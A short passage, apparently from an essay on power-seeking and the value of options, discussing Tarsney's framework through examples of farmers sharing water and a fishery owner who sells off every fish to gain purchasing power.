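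Some agents are also better off with fewer options. The farmer who keeps postponing restraint, for example, would gladly lease away her surplus water. Tarsney's framework doesn't cover her, since it assumes that agents are certain their preferences won't change and that they will keep choosing the best option. Rivalry is another complication, because when one farmer floods her fields, all twelve end up with less power over their later harvests, including her, even though flooding is still the better choice for her.

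An agent can also gain power by using up an environment, as Clark's fishery owner does when investments pay well enough for him to sell every fish. He can buy more with the interest than he could with his catch, and he can still pay to fish elsewhere.
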